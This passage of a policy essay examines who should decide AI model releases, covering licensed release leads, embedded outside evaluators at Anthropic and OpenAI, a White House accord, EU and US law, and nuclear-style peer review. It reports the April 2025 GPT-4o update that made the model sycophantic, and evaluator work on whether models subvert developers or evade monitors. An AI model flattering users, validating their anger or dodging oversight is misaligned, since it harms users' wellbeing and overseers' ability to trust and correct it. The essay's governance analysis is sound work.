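If she refuses, the 50 organizations keep their access and the wider release waits. She has to give written reasons citing the standard, so the company knows what to fix. It might repair the monitoring and come back in three weeks, or propose a release to a smaller group that she could accept. If executives went ahead without her signature, they would break the law. Under a rule like NSPE's, she would then have to notify the regulator and withdraw.

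The company might look for someone else to sign. Engineering rules allow one engineer to take over from another but make it hard to do so casually. The California Code of Regulations lets a successor take charge when the first engineer is unavailable, if the successor exercises the necessary control and accepts responsibility for the engineering decisions. In New Jersey, engineers may seal work that someone else prepared only if they directed it. NSPE's *Engineering Judgment Overruled* describes an earlier case in which a client wanted an engineer to review and stamp the design of a skylight curb. The society's ethics board had decided that this would be unethical, partly because he had not been in charge of the design.

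A second release lead under similar rules would have to go through the evidence, question the staff and perhaps order new tests, rather than sign after reading a summary. This could take weeks. If she then disagreed with the first lead, the company would have a second opinion based on her own review, which could be useful because the first lead may have been wrong.

However, the engineering rules do not handle refusals well. Under the Florida Administrative Code, an engineer who wants to reuse another's sealed work must first notify the original engineer in a verifiable way. But a release lead who refuses has sealed nothing, so such a rule might not apply. If a company asks a second lead after the first refuses, a law for AI should require it to give the second lead the first one's written reasons and send a copy to the licensing board. The board could then see if a company kept asking until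 somebody agreed. Stopping a company from hiring a lenient lead in the first place would be harder, although the board could examine her past decisions.

### What happened to software licences

American software engineers had a similar argument in the 1990s. Since 1937, Texas had allowed only licensed people to use "engineer" as a professional title, and in June 1998 its licensing board voted to include software engineering. A bill to halt the new licences died in committee in 1999. Opponents had warned that companies would avoid the state, but a member of the board's advisory committee later wrote in Communications of the ACM that he knew of no evidence that they had.

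Few people applied, and in May 2002 the board listed 44 licensed software engineers, at employers such as IBM, Motorola and the US Air Force. The number might have been lower without a Texas rule that let people with 12 or 16 years of experience skip the exams if other licensed engineers endorsed them.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, opposed the licences. Since 1993 it had worked with the IEEE Computer Society to turn software engineering into a profession, work that included a code of ethics and recommendations for university courses. Then Texas asked the two societies to help design its licensing exam. In May 1999 the ACM's council called licensing "premature" and said it would not solve the problems of software quality. A year later the ACM left its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society.

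The ACM gave its reasons in Communications of the ACM. Software engineers would have had to pass the general engineering exams, which cover subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The ACM also feared that people would take a licence as an assurance that its holder could produce consistently reliable software, and it thought the field knew too little to give that assurance. The council's defence, *Not Now, Not Like This*, acknowledges that the magazine had published two columns in favour of licensing. A contributor to another column in the magazine argued that licensing had a good record of helping young fields to mature.

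NCEES, the body that sets American engineering exams, introduced a national exam for software engineers in 2013. It had offered the exam five times, to a total of 81 candidates, when it announced that the April 2019 sitting would be the last. In April 2017 the exam had 15 first-time takers, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to NSPE (2018). IEEE-USA InSight attributed part of the low demand to the general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first, because many competent software engineers had not studied for it.

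Tim Miller, NCEES's director of exam services, had a simpler explanation. He told NSPE that few people will take an exam if the state boards don't regulate the work. Someone who wrote banking software could do the same job without the licence. The exam's failure therefore suggests that a voluntary licence for AI engineers would attract few of them, but it is poor evidence against a compulsory signature, which would give each developer an immediate reason to employ licensed people.

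The ACM's worry about false assurance applies more directly to AI. Subscribers could easily mistake a release lead's signature for a promise that the model won't hurt them. Narrow certificates would help if the company published exactly what she had certified and did not advertise the model as "professionally approved".

Canada instead had trouble defining the work. Every province and territory restricts the title of software engineer, but each regulates the work under its own law. NiFhaolain and colleagues report that the national body for engineering regulators has found this troublesome, because software engineering overlaps with ordinary software development. Licensing everyone who does "AI engineering" would raise the same difficulty, but regulators could much more easily define a requirement for one signature on one kind of release.

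The security expert Bruce Schneier, who commented on a draft of Sharma's article, wrote in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) that he could see the appeal of licensing but had never thought it feasible, and wasn't sure that it had become so. He didn't give his reasons in the post. The history of software engineering gives his view some support, since advocates of licensing had years to build a profession and ended up with an exam that hardly anyone took. But no law stopped a product from shipping without a licensed engineer's signature, so nobody has really tested the version of licensing most likely to work.

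### Is there a standard to apply?

A release lead needs a standard to justify her refusal. Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science, doubts that AI work has one yet. He notes in *AI Malpractice* (2024) that scholars argue that people who build AI owe special duties to the public but agree little on what those duties require.

In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. In a malpractice case, it decides only whether the professional departed from the customary practice of the field, which can include a minority school of thought. Choi thinks this special treatment makes sense when the work requires much uncertain judgement, bad outcomes are unavoidable and society can't do without the service. Doctors meet all three conditions. Some patients die even under good care, and a jury could too easily blame the doctor.

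Choi isn't convinced that AI developers meet these conditions. Developers choose a learning method, some settings and the data, but training then largely runs by itself, and many of them reuse choices that worked for others. He expects experts to agree on common methods more easily than they have for conventional software. He also wrote that society didn't yet depend on AI, though this has become less true since 2024. For the near term he prefers strict liability, which makes developers pay for the harm they cause no matter how careful they were.

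These doubts apply less to a release lead than to the engineers who train a model. The lead must decide whether mixed test results are good enough, whether attackers will find something the testers missed, and whether monitoring will keep up with more users. That takes at least as much judgement as setting up a training run. If Choi is right that experts will come to agree on methods, the lead would have a firmer basis for refusing.

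The customary standard could also be too lenient, because it takes the industry's habits as given. If every large developer allowed three days to review a new model, three days would be the custom, and a lead who signed after three days would have a good defence. She could also defend a permissive decision by pointing to a minority of respectable experts who agreed with her. To prevent this, the licensing board would have to set some minimum requirements above current practice.

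Sharma disagrees with Choi and argues that a young field's lack of agreed standards is a reason to have a profession, because professions create standards. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and accountants had to adapt when clients began to hold cryptocurrency. No profession has rules for every case, but professions can still ban the worst practices and spread better ones.

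Her reply is convincing about the worst practices. A profession could quickly forbid releasing a system whose safeguards nobody had tried to break. But it couldn't have told OpenAI whether to accept Astra's harder-to-monitor reasoning in exchange for its better behavior, because experts haven't agreed on a threshold for that tradeoff. On decisions like this, a licensed lead would be using her own judgement, and another could reasonably disagree.

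Choi and Sharma also disagree about how licensing would affect court cases. Sharma thinks American courts won't apply the customary standard to AI engineers until a licensing system exists, while Choi thinks a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient. In *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, Tobey found that courts had almost universally refused to hold software engineers to a professional standard, at least up to 2018. Lawmakers who want malpractice claims would therefore be wise to create them explicitly.

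### One signature for the work of hundreds

Hundreds of people may work on a model, and no release lead could check everything they did. Engineers have the same problem on large projects. NSPE's ethics board considered a chief engineer who oversaw too many designs to review each in detail but wanted to seal them because he trusted his staff. The board defined being in charge as "direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work". It said he should help set the design's concept and requirements, review its parts as it developed and be available for technical questions.

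A release lead would therefore have to join months before the launch, while staff were still choosing the tests. If she first saw the evidence in the final week, she could only decide how far to trust her colleagues. The company could also divide the certificate, so that the heads of testing, safeguards and monitoring each signed for their own work and the release lead then signed for the whole. New Jersey requires each professional who contributes to a document to seal it and clearly identify their own part.

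But the loss of one person's licence is a small penalty for a very large disaster, and an individual's insurance would be unlikely to cover the harm. The company should remain liable, because otherwise executives could put intense pressure on a release lead and let her take the blame afterwards. NiFhaolain and colleagues say that an architect's personal responsibility is not meant to absolve the company.

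### Licences across borders

Licences are usually valid only in the jurisdiction that issues them. An American engineer generally needs one in every state where she practises a licensed field. Licensing state by state would make no sense for a model that people use in every state on the same day. Sharma's federal board would solve this within the United States. In the European Union, some regulators must already tell their counterparts in other member states when they restrict or ban a professional, so someone struck off in Ireland would find it harder to start again in France.

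A developer could still move its release team to a country with no such rules. One answer is to base the requirement on where the users are. To offer its model in the United States, a company would need the signature of someone licensed there, wherever its engineers worked. This could work for models a company hosts. It would do little about published weights, as one of Schneier's readers pointed out in a comment, because people can download models made anywhere in the world.

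### Who would control the profession?

Licensed workers benefit when licences are hard for others to get. Nearly a third of American workers now need a licence, according to Sharma, and some of the requirements are hard to defend. Cosmetologists must on average complete ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. In AI, large companies could support training rules that only they could afford to follow, or standards based on their own methods.

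Sharma accepts that professions sometimes protect themselves at the public's expense, and she draws her safeguards from the history of medicine. Doctors let state legislatures write medical standards into law, but the standards went out of date and patients could not challenge them as too low. She therefore wants the federal government to leave the detailed standards to the profession and to stop insurers from weakening them. State medical boards have lacked the staff and money to discipline doctors properly, so she would fund the AI board well. She would also make its disciplinary process more open and possibly give enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), much as the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces accounting standards.

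Her third concern is that practising doctors hold most of the seats on medical boards and have used them to limit entry to the profession. Half the seats on her AI board could go to people who don't practise AI engineering, and the FTC could bring antitrust cases against the board. She adds that licensing individuals should threaten competition less than licensing companies or models. Licensed engineers can take their qualification to a start-up and use it to reassure investors.

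Turner and Goodman also respond to the complaint that regulating individuals would slow growth. They expect firms to benefit because customers would have more reason to trust their products, and they point to the international reputation of Britain's lawyers and accountants. This may be true of companies that sell to hospitals or banks, but it is less obviously true of a company racing to release a model before its rivals, for which a refusal in the final week would simply be a loss.

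Sharma's safeguards deal better with entry to the profession than with the content of its standards. Lay members can see that an exam fee is too high, but they would find it much harder to notice that a testing standard was too weak. Most of the people who could tell them work for the companies the standard would restrain, so the board would need some technical experts with no job or shares at a developer.

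A small profession might also struggle to discipline itself. A licence only for people who sign major releases would be easier to define and quicker to introduce than Sharma's, which she says could take years. But it might have only a few dozen holders, who would know one another and might hope to work for one another's employers, so they would be poorly placed to judge each other's mistakes. If lawmakers chose the narrow licence, they would have to give discipline mainly to outsiders, and the profession would lose much of the self-government that other professions have.

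## The case for outside evaluators and shared industry bodies

Outsiders could set or check limits on how widely a company may release an AI system, leaving the company to choose within them. The main argument for this is that no body inside the company can be independent enough, since licensed professionals, safety reviewers and directors all depend on the company for pay, information or both.

The second argument is about competition. If one developer spends three extra months on its safeguards, customers can move to a rival that doesn't, so it is hard for any company to hold back for long by itself. If every developer has to wait, the careful one loses much less business. Both arguments apply even if all the executives involved are honest.

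Outsiders could have powers ranging from inspecting the company to forbidding a release. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder. He took the Federal Aviation Administration as his example, which inspects aircraft designs before they carry passengers. So far, developers have granted outsiders powers much closer to inspection.

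### The September pledges

Outside testers have often had to work on terms the developer set. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results. The UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards.

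An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and can see some or all of what the developer's staff can see. In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would give a third-party team ongoing, "employee-like" access, whether or not its rivals did the same. The team would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the company's finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

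The pledge was part of a larger plan to slow the industry down. Amodei also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI progress. Such an agreement would be fragile if each company suspected the others of cheating, and evaluators inside every company could reduce that suspicion. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a developer does what it claims.

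Sam Altman promised within days that OpenAI would have evaluators with employee-like access too.

### METR at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

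The publication terms matter at least as much as the access. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. These terms followed some hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

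Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that METR's team is big enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Six people who also have to design their own tests could spend most of their time reading. Krell still preferred the arrangement to nothing. It would help if METR concentrated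 on a few decisions, such as the last two major releases, and followed each from the first test to the launch.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who build them, got the terms that outsiders know most about. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine four claims:

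- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behavior.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

In the first stage, Apollo will get selected public and unreleased models, model snapshots from different points in training, relevant training data, test results, and records of suspicious behavior that OpenAI's monitors flagged. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

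The rule on conversations is stricter. Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this only if it confirms it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the findings, but readers might never learn about the monitor. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

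The other agreements are narrower or less clearly independent. METR can set its own priorities as it looks for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

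The assessors do not have employee-level access in the ordinary sense. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and it expects to deepen the relationships.

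OpenAI is right about the lack of standards, but Anthropic had none to follow either and gave METR considerably more. The more serious gap for release decisions, which Mowshowitz also points out, is that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor could find that OpenAI's alignment tests were weak without learning whether executives had known this when they approved a launch. OpenAI and Transluce do intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform releases.

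### What an evaluator's finding can change

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Payment could add to that pressure, but METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although developers give it free access to models. Other organizations could have closer commercial ties to developers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

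METR's record suggests that an invited evaluator can still be blunt. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated AI research and wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". The report relied on a survey about how staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

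But Anthropic did not need METR's agreement to keep its models on sale. A bad review can embarrass a company, inform its directors or give a regulator a starting point for an inquiry. To give the review more influence, a developer could promise not to widen a release until its board had answered the evaluator's objections in writing. The evaluator would then almost have the power to delay the wider release, though the board would still make the decision.

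The choice of evaluator is easier to fix. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry set standards for independent evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. If a public body kept a list of approved evaluators and assigned them to companies, a company couldn't replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. The developer could still refuse access unless the law required it.

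### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). The accord commits them to four layers of controls and audits, which together resemble the three lines model with a board committee on top. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording of the four layers.

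| Layer | What the companies promise | Does it let anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models during training and deployment, and to ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | No, although a company could build a control that halts a dangerous task |
| Internal team | To "empower" a team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Not expressly; it depends on what the company lets the team do |
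| External auditor or evaluator | To work with an outsider who assesses whether the controls operate as intended | No |
| Independent board committee | To have directors receive reports from the other layers and ensure that the company fixes problems | Not expressly, but a committee could reasonably insist on a fix before launch |

The committee comes closest to having a veto, and OpenAI's committee already has one from another source. The promise could be a real improvement for a company that had no such committee before September.

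The auditor's task is to find out whether controls are "operating as intended". Somebody also has to judge whether the controls are strong enough for the planned release, but the accord doesn't assign that task to anyone. If a company intends its monitor to catch half of all attempts to misuse a model, and it does, the auditor could truthfully give a good report even if half is far too few.

The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so the companies choose their own, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord may still have had some effect, because OpenAI cited it when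 announcing the November agreements.

### What binding law requires of the decision

Laws on advanced AI say much more about how a company documents severe risks than about who inside it should decide.

The European Union goes furthest, with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Code assigns oversight of severe risks to the board in its supervisory role, for example through a risk committee. Executives such as the head of research are responsible for managing the risks, another executive such as a chief risk officer supports and monitors their work, and someone like a chief audit executive tells the board whether that work is adequate. Each of them must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

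Signatories also write their own criteria for acceptable risk in advance, apply those criteria themselves, and must not proceed with a release that fails them. The Code expects independent outsiders to test the model too, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The outside testers should have "appropriate" access, a term open to interpretation.

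The AI Act gives the European Commission a stronger power than any evaluator has. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. This is the clearest power in any of these laws to narrow a release against the company's wishes, though the Commission would probably use it after a launch rather than before.

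California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing its internal governance, its use of third parties, and how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A framework that made the chief executive the only judge and barely mentioned outside evaluators would not by itself break the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is little compared with the revenue from a major model.

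New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let a court review a decision to release a model. Later amendments removed that rule and brought the law much closer to California's, so New York will have stronger powers to demand information than to stop a launch.

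Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety audits, which the other two states do not. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law-firm briefing, also reports that California signed laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors. Two California bills dealt with this subject. Early drafts of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models, and would have given some protection in court to developers whose models were certified. AB 1405 began as a state register of auditors. Validation should make it harder for a company to hire a friendly but unqualified auditor, but even a qualified auditor can only report what it finds.

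In June, Trump ordered a federal review of models before their release, but the review is voluntary (Fortune, 2026). Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation.

### How nuclear operators review one another

Evaluators who work inside one company can't easily tell whether its practices are worse than its rivals'. A shared industry body could compare developers and put pressure on the weakest. American nuclear utilities founded one, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission had told the industry to set higher safety standards for itself and check that operators met them.

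About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team is made up of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work, interview managers and read records. They judge the plant against the industry's best practice, which is usually well above the legal minimum. The team then briefs the utility's senior executives and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The report stays confidential, partly so that staff will speak openly.

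INPO cannot close a plant, but utilities have good reasons to follow its advice. Their chief executives meet every year and learn one another's grades, so a low grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. An accident at one plant could also turn the public against all the others, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

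Utilities also know that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can act if they don't. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In March 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's pressure reached the utility's leaders only after the shutdown. It sent the utility a scathing assessment of its management, and the two top executives soon left.

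### What an AI counterpart would need

AI developers already have a shared body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on testing and safeguards, and its members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities under an agreement announced in March 2025. It doesn't inspect its members, grade them or rule on their releases.

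A body more like INPO would send a team into each developer to reconstruct several recent decisions about how widely to release a system. Internal auditors could do this too, but the outside body would also compare developers. It would need full-time reviewers, the right to interview staff privately, and a way to attach consequences to a poor grade. Insurers or large customers could ask to see the grade. The body could also send the worst grades to a regulator, although companies might then be less frank with reviewers.

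AI developers would find it harder to borrow reviewers from rivals than utilities do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). When utilities founded INPO, they mostly sold electricity to local customers who had no other supplier. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and a reviewer from a rival would see valuable secrets. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill saw a similar obstacle in 2011, when it recommended an institute like INPO for offshore drilling. An AI body should therefore rely mainly on its own staff and bar them from joining a developer for some time after a review.

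Competition also creates a legal problem, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Five developers would probably be fairly safe agreeing to test for the same dangers and publish the results in the same form, provided each still decided alone when to release. But if they agreed that nobody would release a stronger model before June, a court could see competitors restricting supply, since customers would go without the product for just as long whatever the companies' motives were.

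A good motive may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. A 2004 US law limits antitrust damages for standards bodies, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part in them.

The signatories of the White House accord promised to meet regularly to establish standards, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Amodei accepted in September that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, but its answer wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. An agreement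 on timing would need a law that permitted it, preferably with a public official who could approve or end each delay. A government could also impose the delay itself, without any agreement between the companies.

Standards might also arrive too late. A review method for nuclear plants that takes two years to develop is still useful because plants run for decades, but a test for AI models could be out of date by then. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, including third-party audits, depend on prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state. An auditor can't check compliance with a test that nobody has agreed on. Standards for the decision process, such as how long a reviewer must have with the evidence, would take less time to write and last longer.

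The companies with the most staff to send to meetings would probably write those standards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei proposed a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to go public. A limit on the pace of progress would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, and so would costly evaluations if they applied to start-ups.

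Amodei himself doesn't think self-regulation is enough, and in a follow-up essay in November he proposed legislation on testing, audits and embedded evaluators. Rules that apply only above a certain level of capability would spare most small developers. It would also help to give people from outside the industry, including independent technical experts, a majority on any body that sets standards, as with a licensing board.

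## Whether commercial pressure changes release decisions

Several arguments for taking release decisions away from executives depend on the claim that commercial pressure distorts those decisions. The claim is plausible, and OpenAI's account of a failed ChatGPT update gives it some support. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model they could have sold.

### How an honest company can release too early

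In an invented example, a company can release a model now or spend another month on its safeguards. Releasing it now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $50 billion of harm, so the expected loss (the harm multiplied by its probability) is $50 million. Releasing it now would also earn the company an extra $20 million and benefit its users by another $20 million.

If the accident happened, the company would bear only 2% of the harm, because it might go bankrupt before paying everyone and many victims could not prove what caused their losses. Its own expected loss is $1 million.

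| Effect of releasing a month early | For the company | For everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $20 million | $40 million |
| Expected loss | $1 million | $50 million |
| Result | $19 million better off | $10 million worse off |

The company releases the model. Someone who counted everyone's costs and benefits would wait.

With these figures, waiting is better for everyone together once the chance of an accident exceeds 1 in 1,250, but the company can expect to gain from releasing until the chance reaches 1 in 50. At 1 in 100, the company would still expect to gain $10 million, while the expected harm would be $500 million. A law that made the company pay for more than 40% of the harm would change its choice in the original example, provided it had the money.

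Competition widens the gap. Some of the company's $20 million may come from customers who would otherwise have bought from a rival. That part is the rival's loss, so it adds nothing to the total, but the company still has every reason to want it. Customers who switch may also stay, in which case a month's delay costs the company more than a month's sales.

In practice, nobody can measure a 1 in 1,000 chance of a new kind of accident. Suppose the staff honestly persuade themselves that the chance is 1 in 2,000. The expected loss halves to $25 million, and an early release looks right even to someone who counts everyone's interests. Much of the effect of commercial pressure probably comes from making people a little readier to accept the lower estimate. The executive who approves the release may never feel that safety and revenue were in conflict.

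But if 1 in 2,000 is the correct figure, the release is worth making, and a reviewer who considers only harm would be wrong to block it. So a company that overrules a warning has not necessarily given in to commercial pressure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company's longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually candid about the decision to launch.

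The update made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect people's mental health and make them emotionally reliant on the model.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

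OpenAI then reviewed the updated model in several ways:

- Automated tests measured its skills and behavior, and the results generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, along with the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that it felt slightly off.
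- A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. They seemed to like it.

The expert testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But its launch process had no test for sycophancy, so the testers had only an impression to weigh against several sets of good quantitative results.

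OpenAI had to decide whether those impressions alone justified holding back the update. It launched the update because users who had tried the model had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

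OpenAI wrote that launching had been "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when nobody could measure them precisely and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models before launch, and describe known limitations even for small updates.

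Commenting on OpenAI's longer post, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers' vibe checks (Willison 2025). That is a fair reading, but the testers' warning was vague, and OpenAI would release very few updates if every vague doubt could stop one.

### Was that commercial pressure?

OpenAI does not mention revenue, rivals or a deadline in its account. A charity that gave its model away could have made the same mistake by trusting numbers more than impressions. The episode is therefore good evidence that a company can overrule a correct warning, but weaker evidence of why it would do so.

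The A/B test results that settled the argument for launching were close to commercial measures, though. Such a test records whether people like a version and how they use it, which is roughly what a company selling subscriptions wants to know. Staff who defended the launch could truthfully say that users preferred the update, without having to say it would be good for business, while those with doubts had no comparable measurement.

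There is also some sign of haste. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that, days before the withdrawal, an OpenAI employee boasted on X that the company had never shipped an update to its main GPT-4o line so quickly and that releases were accelerating. The post suggests that some people at OpenAI regarded speed as an achievement in itself, though one employee's post doesn't establish that the schedule caused the mistake.

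If commercial pressure affects release decisions through what a company measures, then removing the decision-maker's shares will only partly solve the problem. A director with no financial stake who read the same test results in April 2025 might well have approved the update too. She would have needed someone to tell her about the testers' doubts, and probably to explain why a model that users liked could still be bad.

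### Less time for testing

According to Obsolete, the Financial Times reported in the same month that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. One would expect shorter tests from the invented example, because testing time is the easiest part of a safety process to cut. The company saves the time immediately, and nobody knows what a longer test would have found.

OpenAI publicly argued for faster testing on the grounds that developers now often update a model without retraining it from scratch, and it wanted tests that could keep up. The Decoder reported that the framework OpenAI published that April relied on automated tests, supplemented by deeper reviews. A computer can repeat thousands of questions overnight that would take human testers weeks. This approach is reasonable if most updates are minor and the automated tests cover the important dangers.

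The GPT-4o update shows the weakness in that answer. The automated tests missed the model's sycophancy, which people had partly noticed by talking to it, and OpenAI concluded that no launch is "small". OpenAI had more extensive tests for a different danger, that a model would help someone make a weapon, but those tests have the same limitation because an automated test can only detect problems its designers thought of.

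Other developers also fell short that spring. Obsolete reported that Google DeepMind released its flagship model weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and that the first version of the report had little detail. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the capability thresholds and warning-sign tests for its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, it had defined the thresholds but not the detailed tests.

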